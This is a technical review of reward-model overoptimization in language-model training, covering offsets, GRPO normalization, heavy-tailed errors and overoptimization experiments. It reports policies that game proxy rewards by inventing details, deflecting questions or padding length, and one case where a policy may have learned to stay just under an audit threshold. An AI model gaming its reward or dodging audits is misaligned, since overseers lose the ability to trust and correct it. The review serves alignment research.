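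That protection weakens as optimization gets stronger. The odds rise by the same factor of 7.4 whether the feature is common or rare, so a rare feature differs only in starting from lower odds. The feature that began at one response in 1,000 would reach half of all responses at β = 0.029. With normal scores, the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy would by then be about 600 nats.

### Typicality as an offset

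An offset can also depend on how likely a response was in the first place. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favor familiar, predictable text, and write the learned reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y),

plus a noise term. This is a graded offset in which the feature is the log-likelihood of the response under the reference policy. Substituting it into the formula for the optimal policy gives

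π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β).

Among responses of equal quality, training raises the reference policy's probabilities to a power greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7. If one of two equally good jokes is twice as likely as the other under the reference policy, it is about 100 times as likely under the optimal policy. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this because it penalizes responses that were unlikely under the reference policy, and a typicality bonus disfavors them further.

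Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with likelihoods from the base model Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from the base model GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

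This is good evidence that the bias exists, but the power of 6.7 is probably far too high for long responses. The estimates use log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole response. If the bonus depends on the average over tokens, then the power for a 200-token response at β = 0.1 is 1 + 0.57/(0.1 × 200), or about 1.03. Responses matched on correctness can still differ in other qualities, such as clarity, that might correlate with typical wording.

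*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) accepts that typicality bias can persist even when the reward is estimated perfectly, and that more preference data doesn't remove it. However, it finds that diversity loss is not inevitable, since outputs were more varied than the target with some models and datasets.

### From the optimal policy to PPO and RLOO

Training algorithms approach the optimal policy through many small updates. In an idealized update, the algorithm multiplies each response's probability by exp(η × advantage), where η is the step size and the advantage is the response's score minus a baseline, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After T such updates without a KL penalty, the policy is π_ref · exp(ηT·r)/Z. This is the optimal policy for β = 1/(ηT), so longer training has the same effect as a smaller β.

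Without a penalty, the idealized updates never settle, and even a tiny offset eventually pushes a feature's frequency close to 100%. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same contrast in a model of training with an error-prone checker. The share of bad answers ends at 0 or 1 without a KL term, but settles at a single value in between with any positive KL coefficient. That value can be arbitrarily close to 1 when the coefficient is small.

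Training runs may stop well short of the optimal policy, and a neural network may be unable to represent it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small, the objective favors whichever attainable policy has the highest reward, even if it is far from the ideal tilt. Such policies tend to put nearly all their probability on a few outputs. On a given prompt, the feature might then appear in almost every response or in almost none, rather than in the 45% given by the formula.

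**PPO.** Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt makes the updates less noisy. It doesn't change the expected update, because a constant added to all scores cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. PPO's value function predicts the final score from each partial response, and these predictions determine which tokens get credit for an offset. Suppose responses that open with a compliment get a bonus of 0.2, and the policy opens with one 10% of the time. Before the first token, an accurate value function includes 0.02 for the possible bonus. The prediction rises by 0.18 if the policy begins a compliment and falls by 0.02 if it doesn't. The update therefore acts directly on the choice to open with a compliment.

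With the common clipping limit of 20%, a response with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old policy to produce it. Language model implementations usually apply this limit to each token. The limit is reset relative to the updated policy for the next batch, so nine successive increases of 20% can multiply a probability by about five. Clipping can slow the growth of a feature, but it doesn't distinguish a reward offset from a real improvement.

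Adding the same bonus c to every response to a prompt has no effect on the centered scores in RLOO or GRPO, because (r + c) − (mean + c) = r − mean. The two algorithms use slightly different baselines, but *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that this difference only rescales the update. In a group of G responses, GRPO's centered score is (G − 1)/G times RLOO's, or seven eighths of it in a group of eight. The important difference is that GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation.

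### How GRPO magnifies small offsets

Suppose GRPO samples eight responses that are equally good, and one of them has the feature. Their scores are δ once and 0 seven times, up to a shared constant. The mean is δ/8, so the response with the feature is 7δ/8 above it. For a group of G rewards in which k are 1 and the rest are 0, *TRiMS* (2026) gives the standard deviation as √(k(G − k))/G. Here the rewards are δ and 0, so it is δ√7/8, and the advantage is

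(7δ/8) / (δ√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.6.

The offset cancels. A bonus of 0.2 and a bonus of 0.0002 both give the response an advantage of 2.6, and the other seven get −0.4. A single correct answer among seven wrong ones would also get 2.6. (The figure is 2.5 if the software uses the sample standard deviation. Many implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which matters only for offsets of about that size.)

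Such ties are common when the main reward is a check for correctness. *PAPO* (2026) trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B with rewards of 0 or 1 and tracked the share of responses with an advantage of exactly zero because all the responses in their group were right or all were wrong. This share rose from about 40% to 69% during training. Tied groups ordinarily have no effect on the policy. But if the reward also included a small bonus for a feature that 10% of responses have, 57% of tied groups of eight would contain responses with and without the feature, and these groups would produce full-sized updates towards it.

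*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyzes this problem for agents that rarely succeed, where an added reward signal is often the only source of variation within a group. According to the summary in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026), the coefficient on the added signal cancels in groups where every attempt fails, and training can collapse. Dropping those groups or not dividing by the standard deviation can prevent this. The latter paper also examines a complication with dropping groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, removes groups whose responses all have the same reward. If the filter checks a combined score that includes the small bonus, a group of equally wrong answers no longer appears tied and may stay in the batch.

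Learned reward models rarely produce exact ties, but GRPO still magnifies an offset when scores are close together. In the running example, the offset is 0.2 of a group's standard deviation. If the spread of quality shrank from 1 to 0.05 as the policy's responses became more alike, the same offset would be about 2.6 standard deviations. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes this effect in image generator training. Reward models gave similar images nearly identical scores, and normalization turned the tiny differences into what the paper calls an "illusory advantage", which led to reward hacking.

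Normalization also changes where training ends. GRPO usually adds the KL penalty after normalizing, so the penalty, scaled by β, counteracts advantages that may no longer depend on δ. For prompts on which all responses are equally good, with δ = 0.01 and β = 1, the feature's share settles at 10.1% without normalization. With normalization and groups of eight, a numerical solution for idealized updates shows the average advantages balancing the KL penalty at a share of about 42%.

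*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) tests this kind of calculation on a trained model. For a reward with a diversity bonus, normalization shifted the predicted end point by up to 0.19 in probability. With groups of four and eight, nine-billion-parameter policies ended within 0.01 of the prediction. In a group of two, normalization keeps only the sign of the score difference.

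The worst case does not occur in every run. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained recommender models with rewards equal to the share of people who had named an item. It proves that, in groups of eight, an item named by one person out of 40 can get the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One run became unstable, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps, but another model trained normally once the researchers controlled for length.

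*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compared GRPO with and without the division, using a Bradley-Terry style reward. Omitting the division improved both the quality and diversity of responses. When rewards were sparse and noise-free, the division made little difference.

A compromise is to subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as *TRiMS* does. If the batch has a standard deviation of 1, an offset of 0.2 in the tied group gives an advantage of 0.175, and an offset of 0.0002 gives almost no advantage.

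### Large errors on rare responses

A reward model can also make errors much larger than a small constant bonus. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that the KL penalty's protection against such errors depends on the tails of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

If the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. To show this, the proof uses a policy that raises the probability of scoring above t to c/t, which adds about c to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the log of the factor by which the probability rose. For a heavy tail, that log grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like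 the reference policy. Its added reward comes from rare, wildly overrated responses, so its true quality need not improve.

With light tails, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average score. The paper proves a stronger result for a score that is the sum of true quality and an independent error. If both have light tails, quality has no upper limit, and the score is continuous, then the optimal policy's average quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. The running example meets these conditions, and its average quality does grow without limit. But the feature's share approaches 100% at the same time, so the theorem does not rule out policy distortion.

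The paper's measurements suggest that errors in real reward models are light-tailed, which is the safer case. Scores from the reward model Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 outputs of Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, with a longer tail of low scores. An automated search for token sequences with extreme scores found none that would give a policy much reward for little KL divergence. However, light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and the paper acknowledges that errors are probably not independent of quality.

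The tails also depend on how developers scale the reward. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) raised the size of each score to a power such as 8 while keeping its sign. This preserves every ranking, so pairwise accuracy and best-of-n selection stay the same, but it makes the tails heavy. It also makes an offset far larger at the top of the scale. With a power of 8, the difference between scores of 2.2 and 2.0 grows from 0.2 to about 293, while the difference between 0.2 and 0 nearly disappears. In their training experiments, the KL penalty no longer controlled such rewards reliably. A penalty based on Rényi divergence, which weights large increases in a response's probability more heavily, gave more stable results.

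Fluri and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study how a reward model's average error relates to regret, the shortfall in true reward compared with the best possible policy. For a given data distribution that covers all the possibilities, a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are data distributions on which a reward model can meet that level and still lead to a policy with high regret. They prove that similar problems remain when training includes a penalty such as KL divergence.

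Suppose all responses have quality 0 except for one type, which the reference policy produces one time in a million. Its quality is −5, but the reward model scores it +15. The reward model's average error is only 0.00002, and it misorders only about two pairs in a million. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the bad response by exp(15), or 3.3 million, and produces it 77% of the time. Average quality falls to −3.8 at a KL divergence of 10 nats. Best-of-60,000, whose KL bound is also 10 nats, would return the bad response on only 6% of prompts because its samples would seldom include it.

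Low average error gives little protection because the optimal policy concentrates on the responses where the error is largest. A guarantee would require the average error to be small compared with the probability of the rarest harmful response, which can be extremely small for a language model.

A constant offset of 0.2 can't cause this kind of failure. It raises a response's reward by at most 0.2, so the optimized policy's true objective, quality minus the KL penalty, is at most 0.2 below its maximum at any β. Regret would stay within that bound even if the share of responses with the feature rose from 10% to nearly 100%.

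## Overoptimization experiments with a simulated true reward

The calculations so far assume that the true quality of every response is known. In experiments it isn't, and human ratings are too expensive for curves that require many measurements at each stage of optimization. Researchers therefore often use a large reward model in place of human judgment. They label pairs of responses by its scores, train smaller reward models on those labels, and optimize a policy against one of the smaller models. The small model's score is the proxy reward, and the large model's score is the gold reward. Tracking both shows how much of the gain in proxy reward is matched by a gain in gold reward.

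### The original design

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this design. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project on training language models to follow instructions. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. Gao and colleagues kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained the proxies on the rest. They then used best-of-n or PPO to optimize a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty.

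The labels follow the gold scores exactly, so they contain no random errors and no systematic bias relative to the gold model. A proxy that is too small or trained on too few pairs can still overrate a feature, but correcting either problem would shrink that offset. More data would not shrink the 0.20 offset that comes from raters' 55-to-45 preference for lists.

The design also hides any offset in the gold model itself. If the gold model scores lists 0.2 too high, a proxy trained on its labels learns the same bonus. Both scores then rise as lists become more common, and the gap between them stays the same. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

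Later studies suggest that this omission matters. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) used prompted language models to simulate human raters, and found that both the simulated and the human raters preferred longer responses. Best-of-16 selection roughly doubled the average length, from 278 to 570 characters, and an evaluator with the same preference would count some of the added length as improvement.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies against language models that judge which of two stories is better. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the training stage that the gold model rated highest began with the same line. The gold model also rated policies trained by judges that answer directly higher than policies trained by judges that reason first. In two of the settings, a different judge compared stories from the two groups and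 chose the direct-answer group's story in 42 of 80 comparisons, which neither confirms nor refutes the gold model's ranking.

### How gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence and shift all scores so that the starting policy averages zero. Two formulas fit the gold reward R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

PPO: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Under best-of-n, gold reward peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles both the peak reward and the distance at which it occurs. The PPO formula peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). It can't hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope becomes infinite there.

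The formulas are empirical, so the best test of them is how well they predict results outside the fitted range. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula accurately predicted the new gold scores.

The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For PPO, a single α fitted every size and only β fell as proxies grew, so policies could be optimized further against larger proxies before the gold reward declined. More training data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one because it started from better responses. The KL divergence at which gold reward peaked and the gap between proxy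 and gold rewards were almost the same for both policies.

These curves are averages, and the curve for a single prompt can look very different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy's top-scoring answer among 10 candidates was "A sponge". Among 100, it was a description of a tornado, which the gold model scored 0.8 points lower than the sponge. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge.

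At a given KL divergence, the optimal policy should earn slightly more proxy reward than best-of-n, but PPO did much worse. Gold reward rose and fell over a far larger range of KL divergence under PPO than under best-of-n. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting either reward. The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. PPO had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first but reached a higher gold peak. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure of how much different methods have optimized.

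Adding a KL penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, much as stopping the run early would, but did not improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence. This agrees with the idealized updates described earlier, in which a shorter run has the same effect as a larger KL coefficient. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

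Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the rise and fall in true reward with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, mislabeled 25% of the training pairs to imitate human disagreement, and sampled up to 12,500 candidates per prompt. With a single reward model and PPO, a KL coefficient of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization but significantly reduced performance.

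Human ratings also show the fall. In an experiment from *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the proxy reward rose throughout training with ordinary PPO, but human evaluators rated the policy as improved after 79 steps and much worse after 158.

### Why normal noise cannot make gold reward fall

Gao and colleagues use the term regressional Goodhart for the overestimate that comes from noise in the proxy. The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed. Among responses with proxy score c, the average gold score is

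E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from real quality. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has one of 0.5, the fraction is 1/1.25 = 0.8. A response that scores 3 points above average is then 2.4 points better on average. A higher score still means higher expected quality, so gold reward can't fall while proxy reward rises. It did fall in the experiments, and Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise breaks the formula's assumptions or something other than noise caused the drop.

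A small constant offset can't cause the fall either. In the running example, a response with score s has an expected quality of s − δP, where P is the probability that it has the feature. P rises with the score, which reduces the slope of expected quality to 1 − δ²P(1 − P). For δ = 0.2 the slope is never below 0.99, and expected quality rises with the score for any offset smaller than 2.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* showed that independent noise can lower gold reward if its tail is heavy enough, but Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extrapolation. If longer answers are better throughout its training data, a proxy may learn to reward length and keep doing so after it stops helping. Suppose, for example, that quality depends only on length and equals 0.5z − 0.05z², where z is a response's length in standard deviations above average, and that the proxy scores each response 0.5z. The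 proxy misranks two responses only if their z values add up to more than 10, which happens about once in a trillion pairs.

If length is normally distributed, optimizing this proxy raises the average length by √(2KL) standard deviations. Quality peaks at 12.5 nats, when the average response is 5 standard deviations longer than at the start, and returns to its starting level by 50 nats. With d = √KL, the gain in quality is d(0.71 − 0.1d), which has the same form as the best-of-n law. The proxy ranks ordinary pairs almost perfectly, but its error grows as responses become less like those in the pairs.

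The shape of a gold curve also can't show whether a proxy's errors are random or systematic. The earlier bonus of 0.2 per standard deviation of length gave the same pairwise accuracy as random noise of that size, and it also gives the same gold curve. In both cases the fraction in the formula is 1/1.04, so gold reward rises by 0.96 for each point of proxy reward, but only the bonus makes the policy write longer answers.

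Random inconsistency among raters may contribute substantially to the overoptimization curves. *AlpacaFarm* compared rewards learned from human raters, from a varied set of simulated raters with added noise, and from a single GPT-4 prompt that gave consistent answers. Win rates rose and then fell with the human labels and the noisy simulated labels, but did not fall with the consistent GPT-4 labels. The GPT-4 labels also matched the human majority more often, so consistency may not be the only reason.

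### Direct alignment and the amount of data

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related algorithms train the policy directly on preference pairs, so the change in a response's log-probability serves as its reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarization models of three sizes with three such algorithms and used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Runs with weak regularization often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The PPO law fitted these curves well, but so did a formula that is quadratic in d, like the best-of-n law.

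Smaller models and those kept closer to the reference policy relied more on length. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not remove the overoptimization, so length was not its only source.

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theory, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

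σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Mroueh derived the limit in K. The limit in M comes from counting the relevant responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the policy can at best pick the response with the highest reward among those 2pM. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, about 6,000 responses are relevant, which would support about 8.7 nats of optimization.

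In this theory, an ideal proxy scores each response at its expected quality, given the comparisons. Optimizing further against such a proxy makes gold reward level off but never lowers it. Gold reward therefore falls only if the proxy is overconfident about responses its data don't cover.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The gold model compared up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, the researchers recorded the peak gold gain from best-of-n selection across all values of n. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

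The square-root fit remained good when an exponential tilt replaced best-of-n, and when noisy labels reversed about a third of the preferences. However, a linear function of ln M fit almost as well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better with noisy labels. The square root fit clearly better only for the larger proxies.

Under this law, more data helps very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by only 40%. The law also describes only errors that more data can remove. The theory gives every response an independent reward, so it doesn't include features that responses share or offsets attached to those features.

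### Reward models that agree on accuracy but not on features

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, looked beyond the curves at what policies learn from particular proxies. They borrow the term "rent" from economics for proxy reward that gold reward does not back. Their main measure, the capture index, is

1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward).

An index of 0 means that the whole proxy gain is real, and an index of 1 means that none of it is. The researchers express all scores in standard deviations of the starting policies' pooled outputs.

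The policies and proxies came from three families of models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2. Wang and colleagues trained all the proxies on preference pairs from the same pool, which included responses from all three families. The Qwen proxy was more accurate than the others when trained on the same amount of data, so they trained it on only 3,000 pairs. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the Qwen and Llama proxies each ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly.

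The gold reward was the average of two larger reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Averaging them guards against a bias that only one family has, but the two models belong to the same series and their scores correlated at 0.925, so they may well share offsets. The gold reward does not simply favor longer responses, since the shorter response won 55.6% of the preference pairs. Judges from the unrelated Gemma 4 family agreed with the gold reward on about 86% of pairs.

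Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen and Llama policies against each proxy for 600 steps, using RLOO with a KL coefficient of 0.005. Between 41% and 66% of the final proxy gain was not matched by a gain in gold reward. In one run with a Qwen policy and proxy, the capture index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. Gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, so nearly all of the later proxy gain was unmatched.

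Across the runs, gold reward fell by no more than 0.1 standard deviations from its peak. The researchers credit the KL penalty for this plateau, whereas most of Gao and colleagues' PPO runs had none. The plateau still concealed large changes in behavior, as tests with about 300 factual questions and about 300 questions about nonexistent laws, novels and towns revealed:

| Policy and proxy | Capture index | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
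|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy before training | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen policy, Qwen proxy | 0.41 | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen policy, Llama proxy | 0.43 | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama policy before training | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama policy, Qwen proxy | 0.61 | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama policy, Llama proxy | 0.66 | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Neither proxy could check facts, but they rewarded different substitutes for accuracy. The Qwen proxy favored confident details, and policies trained against it answered almost everything and made up what they didn't know. The Llama proxy favored signs of diligence, and policies trained against it typically explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. The two proxies had the same accuracy on held-out pairs, so that measure didn't reveal this difference.

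The proxy's scores on the starting responses didn't always predict the direction of change. On the Qwen policy's responses, the Llama proxy initially scored invented details and honest uncertainty about equally. On the Llama policy's responses, it scored invented details about 0.56 standard deviations higher, yet training reduced invention from 95% to 30%. Deflection probably became common because the proxy scored it even higher than invented details, which a comparison between invention and honesty would not show.

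### Formatting, length and sycophancy

To find out which features the unbacked reward came from, Wang and colleagues used scripts to remove one feature from a response without changing the rest of the text, then rescored it with the proxy and gold models. Removing the formatting eliminated 35% of the growth in unbacked reward with the Qwen policy and proxy, and 8% with the Llama policy and Qwen proxy. With the Llama proxy, formatting accounted for at most 4% under either policy, and lists of external resources accounted for about 5%.

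Best-of-n selection from up to 256 candidates did not exploit formatting. It can move a policy by at most 4.5 nats, while the trained Qwen policies ended more than 100 nats from their starting point. Distance may not fully explain the difference. At step 100, formatting's share of the unbacked reward was −20%, meaning the gold models rewarded it more than the proxy did. The share reached +35% only later, and an offset of constant size can't change sign. Perhaps the policy's formatting became heavier, and the proxy continued to reward it after the gold models had stopped.

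Length accounted for an estimated 14% to 30% of the unbacked reward, based on differences between runs on the same prompt at the same step. The share was largest for the Qwen policy trained against the Llama proxy, whose average response grew from 218 to 847 tokens. This estimate is correlational and overlaps with the effect of formatting. Together, length and the features that the scripts removed explained at most about half of the unbacked reward.

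The results for sycophancy were different. Responses that adopted a user's wrong answer scored 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower on gold reward than other responses, but about the same on proxy reward. Their offset was therefore 0.37 to 1.37 standard deviations, much more than the 0.2 in the running example. Even so, training changed the policies' tendency to adopt a suggested wrong answer by no more than 9 percentage points.

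The covariance formula for policy optimization explains this result, because training responds to the whole reward gap, which includes both the offset and any real difference in quality. Here the two roughly canceled, so the offset removed the proxy's penalty on sycophancy but was too small to turn it into a reward.

The training prompts may also have contributed, because they rarely contained false beliefs for a policy to endorse. But questions about nonexistent things were also rare in the training prompts, and the policies' answers to such questions changed a great deal.

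### The own-family premium

If a proxy reward adds the same amount to every response a policy writes, that offset cancels when optimization compares responses to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this with proxies built on the same base model as the policy. Relative to the gold reward, these proxies scored the policy's responses 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than proxies from other families did. This gap was already present at n = 1, where no selection occurs, and barely changed as n rose to 256. The capture index differed by at most 2.7 percentage points between same-family and other-family proxies, and by 0.6 points when their accuracy was matched.

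Training gave the same result with less precision. At 4 nats, the average capture index was 0.002 higher with an own-family proxy, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.10. The separate results help to interpret that average:

| | Qwen proxy | Llama proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| Llama policy | 0.45 | 0.17 |

The index was 0.28 higher with the Qwen proxy for both policies. The proxies therefore differed in how easily policies could exploit them at this stage, but it made no difference whether the proxy and policy came from the same model family.

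The premium varies slightly between responses because all the proxies overrated text to which their own base model assigned high probability, and some responses contain more of this text than others. Any part of the premium that varied this way could have grown under optimization, but it was too small to measure here. The amount of training data mattered much more. With best-of-64, the average capture index fell from 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs to 0.17 for those trained on 80,000.

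### Random audits during training

Wang and colleagues also trained policies with occasional access to the gold reward. Each response had a probability p of being audited. An audit replaced the response's proxy reward with its gold reward and subtracted a fine of F times any unbacked reward above a tolerance. They set the tolerance so that 90% of the starting policy's responses fell below it. They varied p and F but kept their product at 1, so that the expected fine stayed the same. Because the gold reward was part of the training signal, they evaluated the policies with the Gemma 4 judges, which compared each final policy's responses with those of the starting policy.

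| Responses audited | Fine F | Capture index | Win rate over the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.41 | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 0.20 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 0.21 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 0.11 | 71.4% |
| 5% | 0 | 0.37 | 68.0% |
| all | 0 | −0.26 | 75.7% |

Frequent, mild audits worked better than rare, severe ones, and most of the difference came from raising the audit rate from 2% to 5%. Auditing 2% of responses halved the capture index but hardly improved the win rate, probably in large part because a fine of 50 times the excess makes a few responses dominate each update. The most negative advantage was −28.7 at a 2% audit rate, −7.5 at 20%, and −1.3 without audits.

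Another version audited a response whenever the Qwen proxy scored it much higher than the Llama proxy did. It reached a win rate of 73.1%, but the share of responses audited grew from a planned 5% to 8.2% as the policy changed. Per audit, it was about as effective as random selection. There were also 3.7% more training responses just below the audit threshold than a smooth distribution would predict. The policy may have been learning to avoid audits, but the evidence is weak because the difference from a run with random audits was not statistically significant.

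Two simpler measures did worse than no audits. A small ensemble, which used the lower of the two proxies' scores, reduced the win rate to 61.4%. A length penalty shortened the average response from 424 to 152 tokens and reduced the win rate to 60.4%, while the capture index rose from 0.41 to 0.60.

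## Experiments that add or remove an offset

The Qwen and Llama proxies in the previous experiments led to very different policies, but they differed in base model, amount of training data and many other respects, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Interventions give stronger evidence. Researchers take two reward models meant to differ only in one offset, optimize the same policy against each, and attribute any difference in the resulting behavior to the offset. However, new training data or edited weights usually change some other scores too, which weakens the attribution.

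### Planting a preference for bold text and lists

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced offsets through the training data in *From Lists to Emojis*. They started with 71,600 response pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scores several responses to each prompt, and deleted the examples that contained the format under study. They then added a few pairs, each consisting of a formatted response and a copy with the bold text or list formatting removed, and always labeled the formatted version as better. Because the two versions have the same content, these pairs teach a reward model only to favor the format.

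The test used a separate set of 200 such pairs for each format. A reward model with no offset should score the formatted version higher in half of the pairs.

| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% list together | 83.0% | 80.0% |

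If the percentages refer to all 71,600 pairs, about 100 list pairs were enough to raise the win rate from 51% to 71.5%. With 200 test pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the first change in win rate for bold text could be due to chance, but the first change for lists is far too large for that.

These win rates measure how consistently a reward model favors a format, but not by how much. Because the two versions differ only in format, even a constant bonus of 0.0001 would produce a win rate of 100%. A win rate of 80% means that adding a list raises the score of four in five responses and lowers the score of the rest.

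Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model on UltraFeedback pairs with the formatted responses left in, without planting a preference. It chose the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time, so the planted preferences were not unusually consistent.

They do not report how accurately the planted models ranked ordinary pairs, but their analysis of RewardBench, a widely used set of test pairs, shows that a preference for bold text could have lowered accuracy there only slightly. In each of its four categories, at most 0.13% of pairs have bold text only in the worse response, so a reward model that always chose the bold response would lose at most 0.13 percentage points of accuracy. A preference for lists would be easier to notice in the safety category, where 8.4% of pairs have a list only in the worse response.

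### How the planted formats spread

With both formats planted, best-of-n selection from Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised the share of responses with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. The odds grew by factors of 1.44 and 1.36, respectively. Under the growth law for normal scores, starting from n = 1, these factors correspond to reward gaps of about 0.21 and 0.17 standard deviations if n reached 16, or 0.13 and 0.11 if it reached 256. Gaps of about 0.2 or less, where 0.2 is the offset in the running example, are therefore enough to produce the observed growth.

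The true gaps are probably larger, because the calculation treats all prompts alike. If the policy almost always uses bold text on some prompts and almost never on others, selection can change the share only on the prompts in between, and the gap there must be larger to produce the same overall rise. The start and end of a curve are also not enough to determine whether it follows √(ln n). The planted pairs did not cause the whole increase, since both formats became more common even with the reward model that had no planted pairs, though planting typically made the rise larger.

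Zhang and colleagues started training from a version of Llama-3-8B that rarely wrote bold text. For offline DPO, they sampled five responses from this model for each of about 60,000 prompts, scored them with the reward model, and trained the policy on pairs of the best and worst responses. For iterative DPO, they split the prompts into three batches and sampled responses to each batch from the updated policy. The last column gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by GPT-4.

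| Policy | Bold text | Lists | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

After one batch of 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO had produced about as much formatting as offline DPO did with all 60,000. Most of the additional growth therefore came after the policy began training on its own newer responses.

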